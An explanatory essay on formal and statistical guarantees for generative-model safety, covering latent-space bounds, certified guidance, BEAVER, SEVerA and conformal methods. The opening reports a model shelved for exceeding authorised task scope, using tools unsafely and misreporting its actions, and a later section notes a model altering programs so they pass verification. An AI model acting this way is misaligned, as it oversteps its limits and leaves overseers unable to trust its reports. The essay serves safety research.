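On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking back for instructions. In some internal tests, it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

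According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

The formula for π′ shows how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose that, on a hard task, an agent succeeds within its permissions 5% of the time, succeeds by exceeding them 5% of the time, and gives up 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for finishing, with β = 0.2, multiplies the weight of both kinds of success by 148. The agent then gives up 6% of the time but exceeds its permissions 47% of the time.

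Subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the agent exceeds its permissions would reduce that 47% to 0.6%, and the agent would give up 11% of the time. But this penalty depends on the grader detecting violations. If one violation in ten always escaped the grader, the agent would exceed its permissions about 9% of the time. The problem is worse if the grader relies on the agent's own reports and those reports are inaccurate.

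This example is only an illustration. OpenAI has not published failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, and when it shelved the model, it still planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

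## Proving properties of a generative model

Training can make violations rarer, but the finished weights do not show how rare they are. Formal verification tries to prove an upper bound on the failure rate. A sound bound is certain if the proof's assumptions hold, whereas an estimate from samples can be wrong by chance.

### Worst-case proofs and random inputs

Most verification methods for neural networks deal with deterministic networks such as image classifiers. These methods take a bounded set of inputs, for example every image whose pixels differ only slightly from a given photograph's, and try to prove that the network's output is acceptable for all of them.

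Worst-case verification of a generative model would require an acceptable output for every value of the random latent variable z, and a Gaussian z is unbounded. Suppose a decoder computes f(x, z) = x + 0.1z for inputs x between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 2. Even at x = 1, it fails only when z is above 10, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A worst-case verifier would reject this decoder, just as it would reject one that fails half the time. Language models have the same problem because, in exact arithmetic, they give every token a positive probability. A model that samples at temperature 1 can therefore produce any text, so it violates any rule that forbids even one.

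Dvijotham and colleagues therefore use the specification from the first section, which requires Pr( c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε for every input x in a set X. The decoder in the example meets this requirement for any realistic ε. But proving this for a real network is hard, because checking all the inputs in X is NP-hard even for a deterministic network, and computing the exact failure probability for a single x is generally intractable. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid both problems by computing an upper bound on the failure probability.

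### A bound for Gaussian latent variables

The method first chooses a range for each coordinate of z, and these ranges form a box [α, β]. It counts every z outside the box as a failure. Inside the box, interval arithmetic gives lower and upper limits on each neuron's value in turn. For example, if neurons a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then a − b lies between −1 and 1.

These limits are often too loose because they ignore how neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if a and b are always equal, a − b is always 0, but separate limits on a and b can allow other values. The method recovers some of this information with a dual relaxation. Finding the worst output is an optimisation problem whose constraints are the equations that link each layer to the next. The relaxation replaces each equation with a term in the objective, equal to a multiplier λ times the amount by which the equation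 fails to hold. The network's real values satisfy all the equations, so these terms are zero for them. The relaxed maximum is therefore at least as high as the true one, whatever the multipliers. It is also much easier to compute, because the problem splits into a separate small calculation for each neuron.

The result is a bound that is linear in z:

c·f(x, z) + d ≤ g + ν·z for every x in X and every z in the box

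Here g and ν come from the calculation. Since z is a standard Gaussian, ν·z is a Gaussian number with standard deviation ‖ν‖, so

failure probability ≤ Pr( N ≥ −g/‖ν‖ ) + Pr( z lies outside the box )

where N is a standard Gaussian number. With g = −3, ‖ν‖ = 1 and a single latent coordinate limited to the range from −4 to 4, the two terms are about 0.00135 and 0.00006. The failure probability is then at most 0.0014.

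Any choice of Lagrange multipliers and box gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can search for the tightest one, and a poor search only makes the bound looser. A wider box leaves out less probability but loosens the limits on the neurons. This trade-off gets harder in high dimensions. With 3,072 latent coordinates, about 18% of draws have at least one coordinate outside the range from −4 to 4, and reducing this to 0.1% requires a range of about ±5.1.

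The bound can also be stricter than the specification, because g + ν·z covers all the inputs in X at once. Suppose X consists of 100 small regions, and the model fails in each one on a different 0.5% of draws. Every input meets a 1% limit on failures, but half of all draws fail somewhere in X, so the method could not prove a bound below 50%. Splitting X into smaller sets and verifying each separately reduces this problem.

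Dvijotham and colleagues tried the method on a neural process trained on cumulative distribution functions. Its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 units each. They divided the inputs into intervals of width 0.02 and computed for each interval an upper limit that the prediction does not exceed with a probability of at least 99%, and a similar lower limit. Both limits rose from left to right, as they should for cumulative distribution functions.

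Rising limits do not prove that each predicted function rises, since a function could still dip between them. The paper shows how to write monotonicity and convexity in the required form, but the reported experiment computes only these upper and lower limits. (The printed formula for convexity also has its sign reversed, so it would require the functions to be concave.)

### Certified guidance

Another approach is to change the distribution of z so that the failure rate becomes zero. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate routes for vehicles and drones. Certified guidance makes all its changes before sampling, unlike barrier functions, which correct each sample while the model generates it. It also leaves the network's weights unchanged.

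The user writes the specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until", so a specification can require a drone to always stay at least 5 metres from every wall and eventually reach its goal. The logic also provides a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a trajectory meets or violates the specification. For the wall condition, the score is the drone's smallest distance from any wall, in metres, minus 5. A drone whose closest approach is 7 metres scores 2, and one whose closest approach is 4 metres scores −1.

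The method then searches for safe regions of the latent space:

1. Draw a random z and follow the gradient of the robustness score to a point with a high score.
2. Place a small box around this point, extending 0.01 in each direction along every coordinate.
3. Use a neural network verifier to try to prove that every z in the box produces an acceptable trajectory.
4. Enlarge the box in steps of 0.005 until the proof fails or the box meets another one.

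Giacomarra and colleagues repeated this for up to 20 boxes with GANs and up to five with diffusion models. To generate a trajectory, the program picks a box in proportion to its probability under the original Gaussian and draws z from the part of the Gaussian inside that box. Every trajectory generated this way meets the specification, because the proofs cover every z in the boxes.

Like exact conditioning, the method preserves relative likelihood within the boxes, but it excludes every valid output whose latent values lie outside them. In the two-token model, exact conditioning would keep both "A ok" and "B ok", and "B ok" is ten times as likely. If a verifier certified only the latent values that lead to "A ok", the restricted model would write "A ok" every time.

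The loss can be large in high dimensions. Suppose the latent space has 24 dimensions and each box extends one standard deviation in both directions. Even a box at the centre of the Gaussian would hold only 0.683²⁴, or about 0.01%, of the probability. Twenty such boxes would hold at most about 0.2%. If 8% of the original model's outputs were valid, the boxes would cover less than 3% of the valid probability.

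The tests used four planning tasks: moving an agent through a maze while keeping clear of the walls, turning a car left at a crossroads while staying on the road, reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, and flying a drone between buildings. The table gives the share of GAN trajectories that met the specification. "Guidance" means running a new gradient search for each trajectory, without a proof.

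| Task | Original model | Guidance | Certified guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossroads | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| Obstacles | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| Drone in a city | 47% | 99% | 100% |

In the obstacle task, all the training trajectories met the specification, yet 89% of the original model's outputs did not.

Giacomarra and colleagues also compared the density of the latent values that each method used. In the maze and the city, the log density of the latent values used by guidance was on average about 11 and 28 nats below that of ordinary valid samples, compared with only 1.7 and 4.9 nats for certified guidance. In the other two tasks, the latent values used by certified guidance had higher density than ordinary valid samples. This measure does not show how many kinds of valid trajectory remain, because samples from one small box near the centre of the latent space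 would also have high density.

After certification, the GANs generated 200 valid trajectories in about half a second, while guidance took 20 minutes. But generating trajectories with the original model and discarding the invalid ones took only three seconds and sampled from the exact posterior. Each call to the verifier took about two minutes, so a certified GAN would have to generate nearly 10,000 trajectories before its speed advantage over discarding made up for a single call. Certification is therefore most attractive when the system has no time to retry.

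Diffusion models were much harder to verify. Giacomarra and colleagues had to limit denoising to six steps, add no fresh noise, shorten the trajectories and weaken the specifications. Even so, each call to the verifier took about two hours, and they could not run the city task. They report that verification time grows exponentially with the complexity of the diffusion model and the size of its latent space. Each certificate also applies to only one starting condition, so a drone that starts somewhere else needs a new proof.

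### Expanding prefixes of a language model

Language models allow a simpler kind of proof because they compute the exact probability of every next token. A verifier can follow the possible texts branch by branch and add up the probabilities of those it has checked. At any point,

total probability of texts proved acceptable ≤ satisfaction probability ≤ 1 − total probability of texts proved unacceptable

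The difference between the two bounds is the total probability of the unresolved branches. In the two-token model, the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Expanding A means running the network once to get the probabilities of "ok" and "bad" after A.

| Branches expanded | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unresolved | Bounds on the satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
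| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A | 0.009 | 0.891 | 0.1 | 0.009 to 0.109 |
| A and B | 0.099 | 0.901 | 0 | exactly 0.099 |

The bounds are sound because the probabilities of all texts that begin with a prefix sum to the probability of that prefix. After the first expansion, texts that begin with B can add at most 0.1. The order of expansion matters if the verifier has to stop early. Expanding B first would give bounds of 0.090 and 0.990.

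BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025 and have since revised, always expands the most probable unresolved prefix and stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance. They prove that no verifier of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the network. The theorem does not show that BEAVER is the fastest way to narrow the bounds or settle a particular question, because the fastest way to do either could also depend on where the violations are.

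A real vocabulary has too many tokens for BEAVER to follow every branch, so it keeps only the likelier tokens and counts the rest as if they could all lead to acceptable texts. This raises the upper bound but keeps it sound. BEAVER can also abandon a branch as soon as it contains a violation that no later token could undo. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes computer commands, and any command containing "rm", which deletes files, is a violation. Eight runs of the network give a lower bound of 0.58 and an upper bound of 0.91. Rejecting forbidden commands as soon as they appear takes three fewer runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

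### Results for models with up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, covering privacy, code security and toxicity. Each task had 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. Responses were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two. A response failed the privacy task if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. It failed the code task if a set of pattern-matching rules flagged the code as insecure, and the toxicity task if a classifier gave the text a high toxicity score.

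A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that its failure probability was above 10%, safe if BEAVER proved that it was at most 10%, and open if BEAVER could prove neither.

| Model | Privacy (risky / safe / open) | Code (risky / safe / open) | Toxicity (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
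| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Model size was not the main obstacle, since all 300 prompts for a task took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model. The privacy task was the easiest because its responses are short and concentrate on a few likely addresses. On the code task, 46% of the prompts remained unresolved.

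The baseline verifier draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the computation. But this baseline also has to prove its answers with certainty. For a threshold as high as 10%, ordinary counting can be convincing after a few dozen samples, so BEAVER's main advantage here is that its bounds cannot be wrong by chance.

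Much rarer failures are beyond its reach, as tests of Qwen3-4B on the code task with different tolerances indicate.

| Tolerance | Average gap between the bounds | Average runs of the network per prompt | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 99 |

Proving a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires a gap of less than 0.001. If the average gap kept shrinking at the same rate, reaching that level would take on the order of 10¹¹ runs per prompt. Longer responses make the problem worse, because their probability is spread over far more texts. The bounds apply only to sampling at temperature 1 and to the first 32 tokens of a response.

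Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this chain is far too long to expand in this way. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the chains and used BEAVER only on the answers that follow each one. Among chains containing draft code that passed the security rules, BEAVER proved that the answer was risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added.

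In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same tree of possible texts for harmful answers. Their program favours probable prefixes for which the model's activations point in a direction associated with harm. If this direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful texts, but the probabilities of those it finds still give a valid lower bound on the probability of harm. For Llama-3.2-3B and a request for the ingredients of an explosive, the bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ after 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer.

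This method can prove that a model is capable of harm but not that it is safe, because the unexplored part of the tree may contain any number of harmful texts. The second phase of the published pseudocode also does not remove a harmful text after counting it, so the same text could be counted twice. The bound is sound only if the implementation prevents this.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and found that it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did on the same budget. On the toxicity task with Gemma-3-12B, for instance, it certified 20 of 50 prompts and BEAVER certified 47. But the test was for failure probabilities above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer failures.

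Certificates for whole collections of prompts still depend on statistics. From their 300 code prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 27% of all the prompts they could have drawn are risky. They also mention other recent methods that give statistical guarantees for conversations with several turns or for an agent's choice of tools.

### Guaranteed safe AI

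*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative guarantees as a general approach to AI safety. Under its definition, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

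Certified guidance has simple versions of all three parts. Its world model is a map of fixed obstacles, its specification is a formula in temporal logic, and its verifier computes bounds on the network's output. BEAVER has a specification and a verifier but no world model, because its checkers examine only the text. The text is not enough to check many rules, since a command that deletes files may be harmless on a test machine but disastrous on a hospital's server.

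*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that a world model should cover every future effect that matters for the specification, but need not be complete. Where feasible, the model should err on the side of caution. For example, if a drone may drift up to two metres from its planned route, the map can show every building as two metres larger on each side. A proof that the planned route avoids the enlarged buildings then also shows that the drone will avoid the real ones if it drifts by up to two metres.

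The results so far support the objection that such proofs do not scale, at least for methods that analyse the generative model itself. Dvijotham and colleagues verified a network with three small layers, and certified guidance took hours for each check of a six-step diffusion model. BEAVER handles a model with 70 billion parameters, but only for responses of up to 32 tokens. Proofs about a single output, which the next section covers, avoid much of this difficulty.

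The world model may also be wrong. If the proof gives a bound of one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the overall bound is

probability of a violation ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01

More computation can improve only the first term. In the drone example, the second term would include strong winds, a new crane and a faulty position sensor.

A further objection is that a formal property can differ from the behaviour people want. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. Their privacy checker would miss a leaked address that was not on its list, and it would fail a response that only repeated a listed address from the prompt. In the explosives example, the checker looked for three chemical names, so it would count an answer as harmful if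 it refused to help but mentioned one of them.

Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, use the same checkers, so unreliable checkers undermine those methods too. They also tested how much the results depend on the toxicity classifier's threshold. In an earlier set of 318 prompts for Gemma-3-12B, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the number of risky prompts only from 251 to 242. This suggests that the exact threshold matters little, but it does not show that the classifier recognises what people would consider toxic.

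The gap is smaller for narrow rules, such as one that forbids a model from revealing a particular password. Even then, a checker that looks for the exact password will accept a response that spells it backwards.

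## Checking each output before it is used

A developer who cannot prove anything about a model can still control which of its outputs reach the user. A verifier checks each output, and the system discards those that fail. If the verifier never accepts an output that breaks the specification, no such output reaches the user, whatever the model's size or weights. Checking one finished output is usually far easier than reasoning about every output the model could produce.

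### Tries and fallbacks

If each proposal independently passes with probability s, the average number of tries is 1/s, as with any rejection sampling. With a limit of K tries, the chance that nothing passes is (1 − s)ᴷ. For K = 5, this is about 1% when s is 0.6, but 77% when s is 0.05. The pass rate also varies between prompts and may be zero for some, so no limit is guaranteed to be high enough for every prompt.

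A program that must always return something therefore needs a fallback, an acceptable output that does not depend on the model. A chatbot can refuse, and a route planner can return a route that somebody has already checked. The fallback is usually less useful than a good proposal from the model.

### Contracts on model calls

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents, which are programs that call language models and other tools. The user specifies which inputs are valid, what conditions the output must meet and how to score performance. A language model called the planner then writes the agent in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier can prove that a program meets stated conditions.

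Each model call inside the agent has a contract, a condition that its result must meet. The call works as follows:

1. Draw an output from the model and check it against the contract.
2. If the output passes, return it.
3. If it fails, tell the model which conditions it broke and try again, up to five tries in total.
4. If all five tries fail, run a fallback program that contains no neural network.

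Dafny proves in advance that the fallback meets the contract, so the call meets it whether or not the model succeeds. Dafny then uses only the contracts to prove that the whole agent meets the user's specification on every valid input. The proof does not depend on the models' weights, so developers can retrain the models without invalidating it.

In one example, the agent has to recover the formula √(1.23x) from noisy data. The user knows only that, for non-negative x, the result is at least x^0.8 when x ≤ 1 and at least √x when x ≥ 1. One candidate program computed a·x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected it because its result could fall below these bounds. Another program computed a·x^d, with contracts that keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. If a network outputs a value outside its range, the fallback moves it to the nearest limit.

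This program always meets the specification. When x is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so x^d is at least x^0.8. When x is above 1, x^d is at least √x because d is at least 0.5. Multiplying x^d by a number that is at least 1 preserves both inequalities. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true formula.

The theorem assumes that the user's checkers and mathematical axioms are correct, and the experiments also rely on a tool that translates Dafny into Python. One axiom, as printed in the paper, is that if a number is at most 1, raising it to a higher power never gives a larger result. This is false for negative numbers, since (−1)² is greater than (−1)¹. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's example, where x is never negative, but it could invalidate a proof about negative inputs.

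### Results on four kinds of task

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on three kinds of task besides finding formulas. In program annotation, the agent adds notes to an existing program to help Dafny verify it, without changing the program's code. In customer service, the agent handles requests to a shop or an airline and must follow company policies, such as those on refunds. A checker examines each action before the agent carries it out. In the mathematics task, the agent turns a word problem into a symbolic expression.

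| Task | Violations, model alone | Success, best earlier method | Success, SEVerA | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation (HumanEvalDafny) | 8.1% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| Annotation (DafnyBench) | 10.3% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 76.3% | 42.2% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 68.4% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| Mathematical expressions | 10.6% | 44.7% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

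SEVerA had no violations on any of these tasks. For the formulas, it found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. Up to 63% of the formulas from one earlier method and 34% from another violated the specification on test data.

The airline agent never broke a policy, but it did not complete the task for nearly half of its customers. Some of the test sets were small, with only 38 airline requests and 47 mathematics problems left after cases were set aside for training and examples. The gains over the best earlier methods therefore correspond to five requests and ten problems. Part of the gain in mathematics came from retraining the model; without retraining, SEVerA scored 53.2%.

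The annotation task shows how a check can miss part of what the user wants. On HumanEvalDafny, Dafny verified 76.8% of the programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced on its own, but some passed only because the model had altered the original program. The share that passed without alterations was 73.7%. SEVerA's contract includes a comparison with the original, and its fallback returns the original without annotations.

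Telling the model which conditions it broke reduced fallback use on HumanEvalDafny from 9.1% to 5.1%. But with this feedback the tries are no longer independent, so the accepted outputs do not follow the posterior as they would with plain rejection sampling. Average time per program rose from 9.8 seconds for the model alone to 18.2 seconds.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong output. Suppose that 5% of a model's proposals are right, and that the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. For each proposal,

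chance of being right and accepted = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

chance of being wrong and accepted = 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

About 71% of accepted outputs are right, since 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.019) ≈ 0.71. The verifier accepts only 2% of wrong outputs, but there are 19 times as many wrong outputs as right ones.

More tries make it more likely that the verifier accepts an output. But an output accepted on the fiftieth try is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first, because every proposal comes from the same distribution and goes through the same verifier.

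| Limit on tries | Right output | Wrong output | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.8% | 8.3% | 70.9% |
| 15 | 46.0% | 18.4% | 35.6% |
| 50 | 69.1% | 27.7% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 71.4% | 28.5% | 0.1% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that a verifier's mistaken acceptances lower the chance of a right output by at most the number of tries times the rate at which it accepts wrong proposals. With few tries, the system therefore succeeds almost as often as it would if the verifier rejected every wrong proposal. As the number of tries grows, its success rate approaches a ceiling, which is 71% here.

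When tasks differ in difficulty, an output that passes after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong, because it probably belongs to a hard task. If only 0.5% of proposals for a hard task are right, the same verifier accepts one after about 41 tries on average, and only 19% of the outputs it accepts are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts rechecked accepted solutions to mathematical problems. Language-model judges underestimated how many of these solutions were wrong.

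Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the task's ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted program was correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many times they tried.

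They then subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even with no penalty for computation, the best limit was often five tries or fewer, because programs accepted on later tries come mostly from harder tasks. If the penalty for wrong programs was large enough, the best number of tries for a weak model was zero. In the 71% example, accepted outputs are right about 2.5 times as often as they are wrong, so the system does more harm than good if the harm from one wrong output exceeds the benefit of 2.5 right ones.

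Improving the verifier or the model raises the share of accepted outputs that are right. If the verifier accepted only 0.2% of wrong proposals, the share would be about 96%. With the original verifier, it would be about 98% if half of the proposals were right. Running the same verifier again on the same output may help very little, because it will tend to repeat its mistake.

### Conformal guarantees

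Many verifiers return a score, and a developer has to decide what score an output needs to pass. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets such thresholds using past cases with known answers. Suppose a developer has 99 past cases and, for each, a number that measures how poorly the correct answer fitted the model's predictions. If the next case comes from the same source, its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the past numbers. The set of all answers whose numbers are no higher than this threshold will therefore contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. As *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) explains, this guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

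No program can score every possible text, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling. Their algorithm draws responses one at a time and discards any that have a low quality score or are too similar to one already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or the sampling budget runs out. Past cases determine the three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence. The guarantee is

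Pr( Pr( the set contains an acceptable response ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new prompts, and the outer one is over the choice of past cases. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method has at least a 95% chance of finding thresholds that work for at least 90% of new prompts. Sometimes no thresholds pass its statistical tests, and the developer then has to reject the task or accept a trivial solution.

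One application is writing reports on X-rays, where a report is acceptable if its findings match those of an expert radiologist. The guarantee does not identify which report in the set is acceptable, so a doctor still has to choose. It is also an average over patients, so if 90% of X-rays are routine, the method could fail on all the unusual ones and still meet a 90% guarantee. The guarantee may no longer hold if the hospital starts to see different kinds of patients.

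Other conformal methods return a single response. One by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) splits a response into separate claims, scores the risk that each is false, and deletes those with scores above a calibrated threshold. This can work for a biography, but deleting one step from a mathematical solution may make the rest useless.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) instead conditions the model on the whole response having a high score. Another language model rates its confidence in each claim, and the response's score is the product of these ratings. Three claims rated 0.9 each give a score of 0.73, so the response would fail a threshold of 0.8. The guarantee holds even if the ratings are inaccurate, because the method sets the threshold from past cases with known errors.

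Some prompts may have no response that passes, so Emmenegger and colleagues also let the model abstain. They report that their method produces more useful biographies and mathematical solutions than deleting claims does, under the same statistical guarantee. However, the guarantee limits the average error over all prompts, and an abstention counts as no error. If the limit is 10% and the model abstains on half of the prompts, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong. The finite-sample version also applies to choosing from a batch of sampled responses, and matches exact conditioning only as the number of samples grows.

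### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, because any proof a checker accepts is correct. If a checker fails to accept a correct proof, for example because it runs out of time, the system can try again.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs and that more will follow. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain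 errors. The panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a human still has to decide whether that statement is the theorem the manuscript claims to prove. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), Huajian Xin pointed out that a problem in miniF2F, a widely used set of formal problems, had been formalized incorrectly. One premise should have been that 3n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, but the formal version was different.

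Such errors can make a theorem meaningless. If somebody swapped the two numbers in that premise, it would require a remainder of 11 after division by 2, which is impossible. Any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so Lean would accept a proof of the theorem whatever its conclusion.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release, which lists twelve main formal statements and the axioms each one depends on. A mathematician can check whether the formal statements match the claims by reading those twelve instead of 249 pages.

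### Behaviour without a reliable verifier

Most of the behaviour people want from a model cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. No program can reliably decide whether medical advice suits a patient, whether a summary is fair, whether a message manipulates its reader or whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. These judgements depend on facts outside the text and often on what happens later. Developers can use language models as judges, but they need trusted human assessments to measure how often these judges are wrong.

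Theoretical results also suggest that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can catch every harmful output of certain models.

Checking outputs one at a time can also miss harm caused by several together. An agent might read a confidential file and then send an email, and each action could be acceptable on its own even if together they leak the file. To prevent the leak, the checker has to take earlier actions into account, as the one in SEVerA's customer-service test does. It also needs a rule that covers the combination, which somebody has to think of in advance.
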